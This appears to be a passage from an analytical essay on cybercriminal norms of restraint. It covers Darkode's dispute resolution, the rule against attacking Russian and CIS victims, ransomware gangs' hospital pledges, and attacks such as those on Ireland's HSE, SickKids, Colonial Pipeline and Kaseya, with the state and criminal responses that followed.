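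The sums were small for a forum with Darkode's reputation. Dupont and Lusthaus could establish the amount in 74 disputes, where losses ranged from $20 to $18,000, with a median of $300 and a mean of $1,175. One prominent member, a Russian malware author called Paunch, reportedly made $50,000 a month from his business there and elsewhere. Dupont and Lusthaus think the amounts were low mainly because the disputes mostly involved low-ranking members, who had less money at stake and less reputation to protect. Complaining also took almost no effort, which matters for who does the policing, because someone who has lost $100 will write a post about it even if he wouldn't spend a week hunting for the culprit.

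The forum banned the accused in 12.5 per cent of disputes (20 cases, although the article's breakdown by type of complaint adds up to 21). The accused had to make amends, usually with a refund, in 9.4 per cent and was suspended in 1.2 per cent. The researchers could identify no outcome in the other 76.9 per cent. Some of these threads broke down into insults and jokes until an administrator locked them or everyone lost interest. Administrators joined in most disputes but acted as judge or mediator in only about half of those, or a little over a third of the total.

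Not every unresolved case should count as a failure. Some of the accused were probably innocent, and Darkode didn't routinely issue formal acquittals. It also couldn't ban people who weren't members, and in 60 disputes the accused was either an outsider or someone whose membership status Dupont and Lusthaus couldn't establish. Other cases may have been resolved privately, which the leak wouldn't show because it contained no private messages. An accusation could also hurt the accused's business without a ruling, because potential trading partners could read it.

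Even so, a one-in-eight chance of a ban falls far short of what would deter the attacker in the earlier ransomware example, who stood to gain $3.9 million after allowing for his own expected loss from a crackdown. If *q*, the chance that the others identify and exclude him, were 0.125, a ban would have to cost him more than $31.2 million to deter him. Forums presumably try harder when an offence threatens all their members than when one person has lost $300, so the Darkode figure doesn't carry over directly. But it suggests that *q* can be quite low even on a forum that vets its members and has a section for complaints.

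Darkode was more encouraging for would-be enforcers on the problem of easily created identities. The two most accused members both used several names, and one drew six complaints under five linked identities. Dupont and Lusthaus found that other members often recognized a scammer who had come back under a new nickname. Members also posted warnings about people who traded only on other forums, listing their email addresses and chat accounts. A new name therefore didn't always give an offender a clean start, but it evidently let him back in long enough to cheat someone again, and nobody can count the scammers who returned unnoticed.

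Every named type of dispute on Darkode concerned cheating, unreliability or poor service within the trade. None concerned an attack that had provoked police action against everyone. A cheated buyer has a personal reason to complain, but most criminals have no such reason when someone else attacks a hospital. The closest Darkode came to policing for its members' shared interests was a group of 24 general warnings about unreliable members, some of whom had shared its posts elsewhere or leaked its exclusive software.

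### Why weak justice can still be useful

Lusthaus argues that the Darkode figures show limited success, though he accepts that one could read them as a failure. He thinks even limited success should count when members are anonymous, can vanish at will and have no reason to fear a beating. Legitimate courts also leave many cases unfinished, and legal auction sites have plenty of fraud. Criminals seem to allow for some fraud. Ivan, a former cybercriminal from Eastern Europe, once paid the full price in advance to a programmer he didn't know, who had asked for only 30 per cent. Ivan said that if the programmer had cheated him, he might have posted a complaint and ruined the man's name, but he would more likely have done nothing, since a complaint wouldn't get his money back.

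Lusthaus's better evidence is historical. In the 1990s cybercriminals mostly worked alone or met in chat groups that kept no record of past dealings. Around 2000 they moved to forums that stored every post, so reputations could last, and large-scale trade took off. Then police infiltrated several forums, and an FBI agent, Keith Mularski, became an administrator of one called DarkMarket. Many experienced members withdrew to small circles of people they already knew. Cooperation grew when forums provided order and shrank when criminals stopped trusting them, as one would expect if the forums' rules did some good. But companies were also putting far more data and money online around 2000, which would have drawn in criminals anyway, so the forums may not explain all of the growth.

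Still, the argument is persuasive for trade. It's weaker for restraint, because far fewer failures can undo it. A market in stolen data can flourish even if one deal in ten is a fraud, since traders raise their prices or use escrow. But a rule against attacking hospitals could fail completely with one breach in a thousand, if that breach sets off a crackdown.

Forums also bend their rules for valuable people. Darkode's administrators admitted, without the usual formalities, a well-known criminal who called himself J.P. Morgan, over the objections of members who thought the rules should apply to everyone. Administrators who waive entry requirements for valuable people may also hesitate to expel them, and the most skilled affiliates are the ones able to break into targets that a powerful state cares about.

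### The rule against victims at home

The former-Soviet rule is an informal code that has lasted despite these weaknesses, and it follows fairly naturally from where so many of the criminals live. Lusthaus describes the former Soviet Union as the heart of the cybercrime industry. Several of its successor states kept an education system that trains many capable programmers, but they offer them few well-paid jobs and little capital for legitimate start-ups. The police most likely to arrest a programmer in Moscow who turns to crime are Russian, and he can find victims in almost any country, so he gives up comparatively little by leaving Russian companies alone.

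Criminals usually define the protected area as Russia and the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a loose association that most former Soviet republics joined after 1991. Members include Belarus, Kazakhstan and Armenia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania never joined, and Georgia left in 2009, so a rule that refers to the CIS doesn't protect all of the former Soviet Union.

Ransomware operators write the exclusion into the terms that affiliates accept, alongside ordinary commercial conditions such as the minimum ransom and a ban on attacking the same victim twice. Many also build it into the software. When the ransomware starts, it checks the computer's language setting or installed keyboards, and shuts down without encrypting anything if it finds Russian or another excluded language.

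This check makes the rule much easier to keep than most. If an affiliate has misjudged a victim's nationality, the check can stop the encryption before it does damage, and the operator doesn't have to rely on the affiliate's good behaviour. No equivalent setting marks a computer as belonging to a hospital. The check is still crude, because it would spare a Russian speaker's laptop in Berlin and might let the malware encrypt a Moscow office that runs its computers in English. It also doesn't protect data that the affiliate has already copied.

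### What the Russian state adds

Jeremy Kirk, an analyst at the security company Intel 471, says in Communications of the ACM's *Internal Chat Logs of Ransomware Group Leaked* that Russia lets professional cybercrime gangs operate as long as they cause no incidents at home, and expects favours in return. For example, the state tolerated the crimes of Evgeniy Bogachev, whose criminal network also gathered intelligence on Ukraine and on American agencies. Officials who can order raids and audits are also well placed to demand protection money.

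In Lessing's terms, this is a conditional crackdown in which *c*, the discount for good behaviour, is close to one. A criminal who attacks foreigners faces little repression, while one who attacks Russians can expect a lot of it. The rule is also much clearer than any rule against attacking "critical infrastructure", since an attacker can usually find out which country a company is in.

The rule against victims in former Soviet states differs from restraint norms backed by collective retaliation because the punishment can fall on the offender himself. Russian police can find a man who lives in Russia, arrest him and take his property. They did not need a forum's help to arrest Paunch in October 2013. An affiliate in Moscow therefore has a selfish reason to obey the rule even if no other criminal would punish him for breaking it. Forum administrators within reach of the same police have their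 own reason to remove him if he does. American investigators cannot arrest someone in Moscow who attacks a hospital in Ohio.

Recorded Future thinks that since 2023 Russia has moved from tolerating cybercriminals to managing them. Its main evidence is how differently Russia treated two groups that Western police pursued in Operation Endgame, a campaign against ransomware's suppliers that began in May 2024. In September 2024 American and European authorities seized the infrastructure of three money-laundering services run by Sergei Ivanov, including the cryptocurrency exchange Cryptex. About a week later Russia's Investigative Committee announced that it had detained nearly 100 people linked to the services and seized $16 million in roubles. In May 2025 Germany announced that several alleged members of the Trickbot malware gang had been added to the European Union's most-wanted list, but Recorded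 Future saw no Russian action against them.

Recorded Future's explanation is that the launderers had become an embarrassment and had little to offer Russian intelligence, whereas people around Trickbot and the related ransomware group Conti had supplied information and were worth protecting. Leaked chats from those groups support part of this. Some members openly discussed their contacts with Russian intelligence, and one knew that his contacts in the foreign intelligence service wanted material on COVID-19. The rest is inference, and Recorded Future treats such events as indicators, not proof. It also accepts that bribery or rivalry between Russian agencies could be involved. Some Conti members believed that the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic towards ransomware but that the ordinary police sided with the Americans.

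If Recorded Future is broadly right, criminals still have to spare Russians to be protected, but doing so no longer guarantees protection. It does not cite attacks on Russian victims in explaining why Ivanov lost his protection. A criminal who breaks the rule presumably still fares worse than one who keeps it. This fits how Russian courts have treated criminals who robbed foreigners. Several received suspended sentences, including members of the ransomware group REvil arrested in 2022, and Recorded Future thinks others conclude from this that they risk little as long as they leave Russia and the CIS alone.

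### The Black Basta leak

A breach can also give an insider grounds, or at least an excuse, for revenge. On 11 February 2025 someone calling themselves ExploitWhispers published a year of internal chats from Black Basta, a Russian-speaking ransomware group, and said it was because the group had attacked Russian financial institutions. The chats ran from September 2023 to September 2024. (They include a discussion of what to do about a hospital victim.)

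Communications of the ACM gives several reasons to doubt that explanation. Intel 471's analysts couldn't substantiate any attack on a Russian bank. ExploitWhispers also accused the group's alleged leader, Oleg Nefedov, of putting his own profit first, and accused some members of taking ransoms without supplying a working decryptor. A dispute over money would explain the leak just as well. But even if the attack on the banks never happened, ExploitWhispers evidently expected other Russian-speaking criminals to regard such an attack as a good reason for betraying colleagues.

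The logs contain signs that Black Basta did not take the rule entirely seriously. Kirk says the group appeared to avoid companies in countries friendly to Russia, with an exception in October 2023, when it broke into a South Korean maker of car parts. Many of the compromised computers allegedly belonged to the firm's office in Russia, and the members reportedly went ahead despite knowing this. The chats also mention 533 Russian internet addresses, compared with 274 German and 1,866 American ones. An address in the chats doesn't necessarily belong to a victim, since criminals also discuss servers that they rent or use themselves.

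It's hard to say how much the leak harmed Black Basta, because the group may already have been falling apart. It had named no new victim on its leak site since 11 January, a month before the chats came out. Members reportedly moved to another ransomware group, Cactus, and took some of their attack tools with them. The leak probably did its lasting damage by exposing the group's methods, servers and cryptocurrency wallets. Jambul Tologonov, a researcher at the security company Trellix, thinks members will struggle to reuse these without investigators recognising them. To start afresh, they would have to buy or build new equipment, which is more expensive than just changing the group's name. An insider with access to the chats had therefore imposed a heavier penalty than a forum ban, without anyone's permission.

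### Who still gets protection

The clearest change since 2022 concerns Ukraine. The former-Soviet rule once protected it, and many cybercriminals lived there. After Russia's full-scale invasion, some groups declared loyalty to the Kremlin, and in January 2023 Recorded Future reported that Russian cybercriminals were taking part in operations against Ukrainian organisations and infrastructure.

The rule has also been expanding, though the evidence above could suggest that it is weakening. Since May 2024, Recorded Future has seen ransomware operators forbid attacks on the BRICS countries as well as the CIS. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India and Brazil and, more recently, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. Few of its members have a Soviet past. From a criminal's point of view, their common feature is that Moscow wants good relations with them.

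Both changes make sense if the rule depends on what the Russian state will tolerate. Loyalty to fellow former Soviet citizens would have kept Ukraine on the list and would not have added Brazil. So far, the extension to BRICS appears mainly in published affiliate terms, which are much weaker evidence than an operator giving up a profitable victim. The Black Basta case also shows that a group may give the rule less weight when the victim is a foreign company with only a branch office in Russia. None of this is good evidence that attacks on Russian-owned companies have become common or safe.

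### The debate after WannaCry

In 2017 Russian-speaking criminals debated a rule that no such state would have backed. That May, WannaCry, a ransomware program that spread between computers by itself, disrupted organisations around the world, including British hospitals. Another destructive program, NotPetya, followed in June. Researchers at the security companies Flashpoint and Anomali then studied how leading forum administrators and members were discussing ransomware, and IBTimes UK's *'We are digging our own grave'* reported their findings.

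One participant proposed that his forum ban ransomware. "Allowing ransomware operators on the forum, we are digging our own grave," he wrote. He complained that ransomware drew attention to malware and led companies to improve their security, which would make hacking harder for everyone else. As with a crackdown, some criminals' attacks would hurt the others, but here the harm would come from better-defended victims. He also looked down on ransomware as a business of brute force and luck. He argued that the community's disapproval would make it harder for newcomers to start, though he didn't claim that a ban would end ransomware.

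Nearly 48 per cent of the responses supported him. A respected member of another top forum wished that the mothers of ransomware distributors would end up in hospital, on a resuscitation machine infected with ransomware. Others thought each criminal should decide for himself. One of them wrote, "There is only one rule – don't target Russia," and called everything else a matter of personal taste.

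The forums could have enforced a ban. Flashpoint and Anomali described administrators as extremely powerful, and said that members who defied them risked expulsion or having their identities published. But ransomware sellers were also customers, and in 2017 the harm they did to everyone else was still mostly a prediction. The big Russian-language forums kept accepting ransomware advertisements until May 2021.

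## Hospital pledges and free decryptors, 2020 to 2022

In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, Lawrence Abrams of the security news site BleepingComputer asked several ransomware gangs whether they would keep attacking health organisations. According to *Q and A*, an online account of the exchange, he appealed to them as ordinary people with families and asked how they would feel if a relative couldn't get treatment because ransomware had hit the local hospital. The gangs' replies were specific enough to check against what they did later.

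### What the gangs promised

BleepingComputer published answers from five groups.

| Group | Promise | If it hit a hospital by mistake | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clop | Had never attacked hospitals, nursing homes or charities, and never would | Free decryptor | Commercial drug companies, unless they proved they were working on a vaccine |
| DoppelPaymer | Always tried to avoid hospitals and nursing homes | Free decryptor, after checks | Drug companies |
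| Maze | Would stop all activity against medical organisations until the pandemic stabilised | No answer | None stated |
| Nefilim | Never targeted hospitals, schools, non-profits or governments | Free decryptor and deletion of the stolen data | None stated |
| Netwalker | Had no goal of attacking hospitals | The hospital must pay | – |

REvil and the operators of Ryuk, another major ransomware program, did not reply, TechTarget reported.

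The gangs gave up little by making these promises. Clop, DoppelPaymer and Nefilim said they already avoided hospitals, so only Maze announced a change, and it was temporary. Maze's press release also offered commercial victims "exclusive discounts", which sounds more like marketing than a moral decision. DoppelPaymer excluded drug companies from its promise, arguing on moral grounds that they were making extra money from the panic, but the exclusion also left it free to attack some very rich victims. DoppelPaymer complained that victims lied to get free decryptors, and that one company had posed as a dog shelter.

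Maze broke its pledge almost at once. On 18 March, after making the pledge, it published data stolen from Hammersmith Medicines Research, a company reportedly on standby to test coronavirus vaccines. Maze kept saying that it would not encrypt medical organisations after that date, a narrower promise than stopping "all activity". Clop removed some drug companies from its leak site, but they may have paid. Netwalker behaved much as it had said it would, and in June the University of California, San Francisco, paid it $1.14 million to recover data from its medical school.

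Security specialists disagreed about the pledges. In Information Security Buzz's *Experts Reaction On A Few Ransomware Operators Promise Not To Target Healthcare* (2020), David Carmiel expected Maze and DoppelPaymer to keep their word. Erich Kron thought the gangs were more likely afraid of becoming some of the most hated people in the world.

### The Düsseldorf university hospital

DoppelPaymer's promise was tested six months later, on 10 September 2020, when ransomware disabled the systems of Düsseldorf University Hospital and, as The Local reported, cut it off from the ambulance network. The next night an ambulance had to take a woman with an aortic aneurysm to Wuppertal, 32 kilometres away. Doctors there began treating her about an hour late, and she died.

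DW's *Police probe lethal cyberattack on hospital* (2020) raised the possibility that the attackers had not meant to hit the hospital. They had addressed their ransom note to the affiliated Heinrich Heine University. According to a justice minister's report described in *German hospital hacked, patient taken to another city dies*, they withdrew the demand and supplied a decryption key when police told them that they had endangered patients, and nobody could reach them after that.

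German prosecutors opened a negligent homicide investigation, and news media around the world reported the case as the first death caused by ransomware. But in November Markus Hartmann, the Cologne prosecutor in charge, said the delay had not affected the outcome, because the woman was so ill that she would probably have died anyway. His office dropped the homicide charge but kept looking for the attackers.

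If the press reports blaming DoppelPaymer were right, the group kept the promise it made in March. The attackers handed over the key before the death became international news on 17 September, and they posted no apology, which counts against publicity as the motive. Fear is harder to rule out, because the police had told them that lives were at risk, but concern for patients would also explain what they did. They gave up the whole ransom, and there is no sign that they kept demanding money for stolen files.

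Even with the key, the hospital could treat patients at no more than half its usual capacity while Germany's federal cybersecurity agency carried out the decryption, according to CCDCOE's *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*.

### Ryuk and the American hospitals

In late October 2020 the FBI and two other American agencies warned of an imminent wave of ransomware attacks on hospitals. They were most worried about the Ryuk ransomware. Many of the criminals behind Ryuk also worked on its successor, Conti, and Conti's leaked internal chats show that the gang targeted hospitals deliberately. The Irish Times' *How the HSE cyber attack changed the face of online crime globally* (2023) quotes a member writing that month, "So tomorrow there will be hospitals." Another reported that the gang had already "made" around 30 clinics and hospitals in the United States. The journalist Brian Krebs found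 a message in the same leak that cursed American clinics and set the attack for that week, according to a reader's comment on Schneier's *A Detailed Look at the Conti Ransomware Gang* (2022).

Ryuk's operators had not promised to spare hospitals, but their campaign shows how little a norm announced by some groups restrains the others. A hospital is under great pressure to pay quickly during a pandemic, and if several gangs leave hospitals alone, the others face less competition.

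The campaign also came within weeks of operations by Microsoft and US Cyber Command against Trickbot, the malware network that often delivered Ryuk. The gang may have wanted revenge or needed money. The operations were meant mainly to protect the November election, and they did not treat criminals who spared hospitals more leniently, which a conditional crackdown has to do.

Conti's members discussed a rule about health care but treated its boundaries as negotiable. In 2020 a hacker realised that one victim was an American nursing home and suggested dropping the attack, then reflected that a nursing home isn't a hospital. A colleague argued that nursing homes steal from old people anyway. The exchange was private, so the hesitation probably wasn't for show, but the rule was weak enough that members could set it aside after a short conversation.

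### Ireland's health service

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs public health care in Ireland, with 54 acute hospitals and about 4,000 locations. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board, traces the attack to a malicious spreadsheet that an employee opened on 18 March 2021. The intruders spent eight weeks in the network before releasing the Conti ransomware at about one in the morning on 14 May. The HSE then shut down all its systems to stop the damage spreading, but the attackers had already encrypted about 80 per cent of them and copied 700 gigabytes of data.

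They wanted almost $20 million. The government announced on the first day that it would not pay, and ministers kept repeating it.

On 20 May the attackers, Conti, posted a link to a free decryptor. Tech Newsday's *HSE Ireland Hackers Threaten To Sell Stolen Data* (2021) reported that they still demanded the same $19,999,000, now only for not selling or publishing the data. Conti published files on 520 patients but never released most of what it had stolen.

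Richard Browne, director of Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks international and diplomatic pressure over an attack on a health service during a pandemic had become dangerous for the group. Many security experts believed the Kremlin had told the group to cooperate, though Browne doesn't say so explicitly. The attack came a week after the one on Colonial Pipeline, when the American government was already pressing Moscow about ransomware. Browne's centre had information from inside the group and could tell from the group's urgent messages that the criminals were in a weak position.

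A more ordinary explanation is that Ireland had refused to pay, so Conti lost little by giving the key away. Releasing it might even have helped the gang extort money for the stolen data, by making it look reasonable while it waited for an offer.

Moral scruple is the least convincing explanation for Conti's release of the Irish key. The same criminal network had targeted American hospitals seven months earlier. On the day Conti released the key, the FBI reported at least 16 Conti attacks on American health care, and none of those victims is publicly known to have received a free key. However, according to the US health department, HHS, only 5 per cent of Conti's health-sector victims worldwide in 2021 were hospitals, while 32 per cent were clinics. That could reflect a rule that protected only hospitals, but there are also many more clinics than hospitals to attack.

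Leaked chats from after the attack suggest fear within the group. Some members complained that hospitals and other public infrastructure were too risky and drew too much attention from the authorities. About a week after the attack, a hacker called Alter told an internal chat room that nobody present had been involved and that the group did not attack hospitals. Both claims were hard to reconcile with the group's own records. Alter presumably thought readers needed reassurance, which suggests that some of Conti's staff disliked the attack or worried about its consequences.

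The rule tightened for a time. In June 2021 a member called Rashaev said that Conti would not touch the health sector again under any circumstances. In October a hacker called Dollar announced that he had stolen 8 gigabytes of data from a Florida hospital network, which infuriated a colleague who had told him twice that the sector was off limits. But apparently nobody was prepared to expel Dollar, who was still in the group in February 2022, when he discussed attacking a cerebral palsy charity.

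### What the key repaired

Before staff can safely use decrypted files, somebody has to remove the intruders from the network, clean or rebuild each computer, and get the applications running again. At the HSE this took most of the summer.

The HSE's outside investigators confirmed on 21 May that Conti's tool worked. They took it apart, recovered the key and built a more stable tool of their own, because running the original across the network would have meant trusting the attackers' software. Staff then had to load the new tool onto each affected device, with help from the Irish Defence Forces and others. Every system also had to pass security checks before rejoining the national network. PwC recorded the following progress.

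| Time since the attack | Servers decrypted | Hospital applications fully restored | Community-care applications fully restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 47% | 48% | 40% |
| Two months | 94% | 85% | 94% |
| Three months | 100% | 95% | 98% |

By 21 September, 130 days after the attack, the HSE had recovered 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. PwC still considers the key a major piece of luck. The HSE copied its backups to offline tape only periodically, so without the key it would probably have lost significant data and taken much longer to recover.

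Restoring the systems could not undo the treatment that patients had missed. Five centres stopped radiotherapy, which interrupted treatment for more than 500 cancer patients. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) adds that staff had to enter weeks of paper records into the restored systems, and that some data was permanently lost.

The auditor put the HSE's spending in 2021 at €51 million, excluding staff time and the costs of independent hospitals. By April 2025 the total had reached €102,099,792, according to Thompson (2025), a letter from the HSE's chief information officer to a member of parliament. Two months later the HSE (2025) described exactly the same sum as investment in cybersecurity since the attack. Some of it therefore bought protection that the HSE arguably should have had already, so not all of it was damage. The HSE initially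 estimated that all the recommended security improvements would cost almost €657 million over seven years.

The key also could not undo the data theft. The HSE wrote to 90,936 people whose data was affected, and about 620 took legal action, RTÉ reported. Late in 2025 the HSE began offering victims €750 each, according to The Irish Times' *HSE offers €750 to victims of system-wide cyberattack* (2025). If all 620 accept, the HSE will pay about €465,000 before legal costs.

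### LockBit and the two hospitals

The attack on Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) was smaller, and the hospital received its key much later. Ransomware hit on the night of 18 December 2022. It encrypted only a few systems, but it disrupted phone lines and payroll and made doctors wait longer for laboratory results and scans.

The ransomware group LockBit responded around New Year's Eve, nearly two weeks later. It formally apologised, offered a free decryptor and said that the partner responsible had broken its rules and was "no longer in our affiliate program". By then SickKids had restored almost half of its priority systems. By 1 January it had restored more than 60 per cent without paying a ransom, and its advisers were still examining the decryptor.

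The delay made the free decryptor much less useful, though it might not have recovered all the files even if it had come promptly. Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos said that the gangs are good at scrambling files but "not so good at unscrambling them". Health organisations that use criminals' decryptors recover about two-thirds of their files on average, he said, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Cyber-criminals apologize for attacking SickKids* (2023).

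In August 2022, four months before the apology, a LockBit attack crippled the Centre Hospitalier Sud Francilien in Corbeil-Essonnes, south of Paris. The attackers demanded $10 million, and when the hospital refused to pay, LockBit published sensitive patient data. ITPro's *LockBit issues rare apology for Toronto SickKids ransomware attack* notes that the group's rules at the time prohibited attacks on medical institutions that might lead to patients' deaths. That rule would seem to cover a large general hospital with an emergency department, yet the French hospital received no apology or free decryption key.

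Brett Callow, an analyst at the security company Emsisoft, called LockBit's free decryptor for SickKids "self-preservation". In IT World Canada's *Ransomware gang gives decryptor to Toronto's SickKids Hospital*, he argued that companies would not want to be seen paying people who attack sick children, so the attack could make future ransoms harder to collect. This is the business-reputation motive, and the average ransom figures support it. LockBit's victims paid about $85,000 on average, and the operators kept roughly 20 per cent, or $17,000. Operators who give up their share of one average ransom recover it if the free decryptor persuades one other average victim to pay who would otherwise have refused.

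Callow's argument can also explain Corbeil-Essonnes, where LockBit's share would have been about $2 million if the hospital had paid in full. That attack was big news in France, but the one on a children's hospital at Christmas made headlines in many of the countries where victims bought decryptors from LockBit.

In Fox's *LockBit ransomware group 'apologizes' for children's hospital cyberattack*, Wisniewski suggested that the apology was meant to stop affiliates from defecting to a rival if they thought attacking a children's hospital went too far. Tripwire thought the operators might fear extra police attention, or that disgusted criminals would publish the names of those involved. LockBit had some reason to be nervous about Canada in particular, since police had arrested an alleged member, Mikhail Vasiliev, in Ontario that autumn.

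LockBit's claim to have expelled the affiliate, which would have been the best evidence of a real rule, was apparently false. Britain's National Crime Agency, which seized LockBit's systems in February 2024, said the affiliate had remained active until then.

### A rule or damage control

A group that enforced a rule against attacking hospitals would release keys to obscure hospitals as well as famous ones, soon after learning of the mistake. The Düsseldorf case comes closest. DoppelPaymer had already promised to spare hospitals, released the key quickly once police explained the mistake, and made no further demand, though nobody knows whether it punished anyone. Conti released its key within a week but kept up the extortion. LockBit waited until the story had spread around the world and then lied about the punishment. In both cases, the release of the decryptor suggests damage control more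 than a rule.

A rule can still matter when people keep it for selfish reasons. LockBit's written ban gave it grounds to blame a partner, and some of Conti's members evidently expected colleagues to stay away from hospitals after May 2021. But both groups enforced their rules according to how much trouble a victim was causing them, so a hospital that attracted less attention could expect less leniency.

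The known cases may make publicity seem more important than it was, because most of them became known through publicity. If an operator quietly sent a decryption key to a small clinic, there would usually be no record of it.

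## The Colonial Pipeline and Kaseya attacks and what followed for the attackers, 2021 to 2025

In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline cut off almost half of the American East Coast's fuel supply after an attack with ransomware from a group called DarkSide. In July an affiliate of another group, REvil, attacked the software company Kaseya and reached as many as 1,500 businesses. The United States pursued both groups' money, servers and members, and one affiliate was sentenced to more than 13 years in prison. Restraint depends more on how much the response also hurt criminals who had no part in the attacks.

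### How an attack on office computers stopped the fuel

In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), Colonial's chief executive told a House committee that an employee found a ransom note on the company's office network just before five in the morning on 7 May. A supervisor ordered a halt, and by 6:10 staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline. The company restarted the system on the evening of 12 May.

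The pipeline normally carries about 100 million gallons of fuel a day, or roughly 45 per cent of what the East Coast uses. Drivers panic-bought fuel and prices rose. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing in June 2021 that nearly 16,000 filling stations had been without fuel, according to the hearing record, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022).

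As far as Colonial's investigators could tell, the attackers never reached the pipeline's controls. Colonial shut the pipeline down because it feared that the ransomware would spread from its office network to the network that controls the pipeline. Blount told the senators that even a 1 per cent chance of that justified a shutdown. The probability of a crackdown, *p* in the earlier algebra, therefore depended partly on a decision by Colonial that the attackers couldn't have confidently predicted. But they presumably knew that Colonial ran a pipeline, so they could have applied a rule against attacking such companies.

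Blount believed the intruder got in through an old remote-access account that was no longer supposed to be in use. Senator Rob Portman, citing news reports, said a stolen password had been enough because the account did not require a second proof of identity.

Colonial paid about 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million, on 8 May. Blount called it the hardest decision of his 39 years in the energy industry. His staff had considered running the whole pipeline by hand but concluded that repairing the computers would be quicker.

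DarkSide said publicly on 10 May that it wanted to make money, not problems for society, and that it would start checking the companies its partners planned to encrypt. The claim about its aims is believable. Although the fuel shortage pressed Colonial to pay quickly, a group that hoped to stay in business had good reason to prefer victims that would not draw the president's attention. But DarkSide promised the checks only after the attack had become a national emergency, so the promise is better evidence that the group was alarmed than that it already had a rule against such targets.

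### Who took DarkSide's servers and money

DarkSide closed on 14 May. Krebs on Security (2021), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, reported a message in which the group's administrator said it had lost its leak site and other public servers. The administrator said the hosting company would say only that it had acted at the request of law enforcement. A few hours after the servers were lost, the administrator said, someone moved the money in the group's payment server, including affiliates' money, to an unknown address.

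The administrator also said the group would release decryptors for companies that had not yet paid, and told affiliates they could then contact those companies however they liked. These decryptors were apparently for the affiliates, who could go on demanding ransoms without DarkSide, whereas Conti gave its key to the Irish health service itself.

The administrator did not name a country, and it is still unclear who took the servers. On 7 June, American officials announced that they had seized 63.7 bitcoins of the Colonial ransom. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency*, investigators followed the payment through Bitcoin's public ledger to an address for which the FBI had the private key, which works roughly like a password. The department did not explain how the FBI had obtained the key, and it did not claim to have seized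 DarkSide's servers.

The seized coins were 85 per cent of the ransom. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, believed this was exactly the share of the affiliate who had carried out the attack, while DarkSide received the other 15 per cent. If Elliptic is right, the affiliate lost everything he had earned from Colonial, and this particular seizure took nothing from the operators. (Bitcoin's price had fallen in the meantime, so the recovered coins were worth about $3.7 million when Colonial paid but only $2.3 million in June.)

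Some observers suspected an exit scam, in which operators keep the money they owe their affiliates and blame the loss on someone else. The public evidence that anyone emptied the payment server comes from DarkSide, and a police raid would have given the operators an excuse not to pay. But the FBI's possession of the key shows that investigators did get some of the money. A leader of REvil, whose members were thought to have close ties to DarkSide's, also tightened his own group's rules as if he took the threat seriously. Both explanations could be partly true, since the operators could have taken the affiliates' money after a real seizure of the servers.

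### DarkSide's people under new names

The ransomware group BlackMatter appeared in July, about two months after DarkSide closed. *BlackMatter Ransomware*, an October 2021 warning from CISA (the American cybersecurity agency), the FBI and the National Security Agency, describes the group as a "possible rebrand of DarkSide". By then BlackMatter had attacked several American critical infrastructure organisations, including two in food and agriculture. Its demands ranged from $80,000 to $15 million, the largest more than three times what Colonial had paid.

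The evidence connecting DarkSide and BlackMatter to ALPHV, a group also known as BlackCat, is a little weaker. The FBI's *BlackCat/ALPHV Ransomware Indicators of Compromise* (April 2022) linked many of ALPHV's developers and money launderers to the two earlier groups, but "linked" could mean anything from joint ownership to a few shared contractors. Either way, these people had evidently kept working, and a developer or launderer whom old partners still trust is worth more to a group than its name. ALPHV had attacked at least 60 organisations by March 2022 and typically demanded several million dollars.

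Because of the Colonial attack, DarkSide's operators lost their brand, their servers and perhaps the contents of one payment account. If the American agencies are right about the rebrand, the operators were out of business for roughly two months. An easily adopted new identity seems to have reduced the effect of even a government's response.

### How one supplier exposed 1,500 businesses

The REvil leader's new rules, which appeared in the same message as DarkSide's farewell, banned attacks on health care, education and government in any country and required affiliates to get approval before infecting a victim. Within about three weeks, ransomware had shut down JBS, the world's largest meat processor, including nine beef plants in the United States. American officials attributed the attack to REvil. The new rules did not forbid it, because they did not cover private companies that supply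 food or fuel, even though shutting down such a company had just brought down DarkSide.

On 2 July, before the Independence Day weekend, an REvil affiliate attacked Kaseya, whose software lets a company manage many computers remotely. Kaseya's customers included contractors who looked after the computers of smaller businesses. The attacker put ransomware into the Kaseya product, which then installed it on customers' machines as if it were legitimate software. Small businesses such as dentists and shops could therefore lose files through an attack on a supplier they had never heard of.

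Lusthaus considers Kaseya a leap forward in ransomware tactics, even though Colonial may look more serious. He quotes the security specialist Matt Tait, who says that organisations can't each defend every computer well, so they centralise the work, but whoever breaks into the centre can then attack all of them at once.

The House Oversight Committee (2021) put the number of affected businesses at between 800 and 1,500. CPO Magazine reported that REvil offered Kaseya a master key for all of them for $70 million. That is between $47,000 and $88,000 per business, close to the average of $85,000 that LockBit's victims paid. Kaseya refused to pay.

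The victims included schools and hospitals, which REvil had promised seven weeks earlier to spare. An attacker who corrupts a supplier's software doesn't choose the supplier's customers one by one, so a rule about targets is hard to apply unless it forbids this kind of attack. REvil's approval requirement could have stopped the attack. The operators either approved it or didn't enforce their own rule. They claimed responsibility and asked for the $70 million, so they didn't treat the affiliate as having broken the rules.

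### REvil's two shutdowns

President Joe Biden called Vladimir Putin on 9 July, urged him to act against ransomware criminals in Russia, and warned that the United States would take any necessary action to defend itself. REvil's websites went offline four days later. The Record's *REvil gang shuts down for the second time* attributes the July closure to the group's leader.

The FBI was planning an operation to knock REvil offline, but the group's sites disappeared before it began, according to The Hill's *FBI withheld decryption key for Kaseya ransomware attack for three weeks*. The timing would fit fear of the American government or a private request from a Russian official. Nobody has shown why the sites disappeared, and the leader may simply have wanted to vanish while the group was famous.

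Shortly after the attack, the FBI obtained the universal key, which could unlock the files of all Kaseya's affected customers. It kept the key for nearly three weeks because releasing it could have alerted REvil that investigators were inside its systems. The House Oversight Committee complained that the delay might have cost victims millions of dollars. Kaseya did not announce until late July that it had received a key from a "trusted source". By then, REvil's sites had been offline for more than a week, and the planned operation had lost its target.

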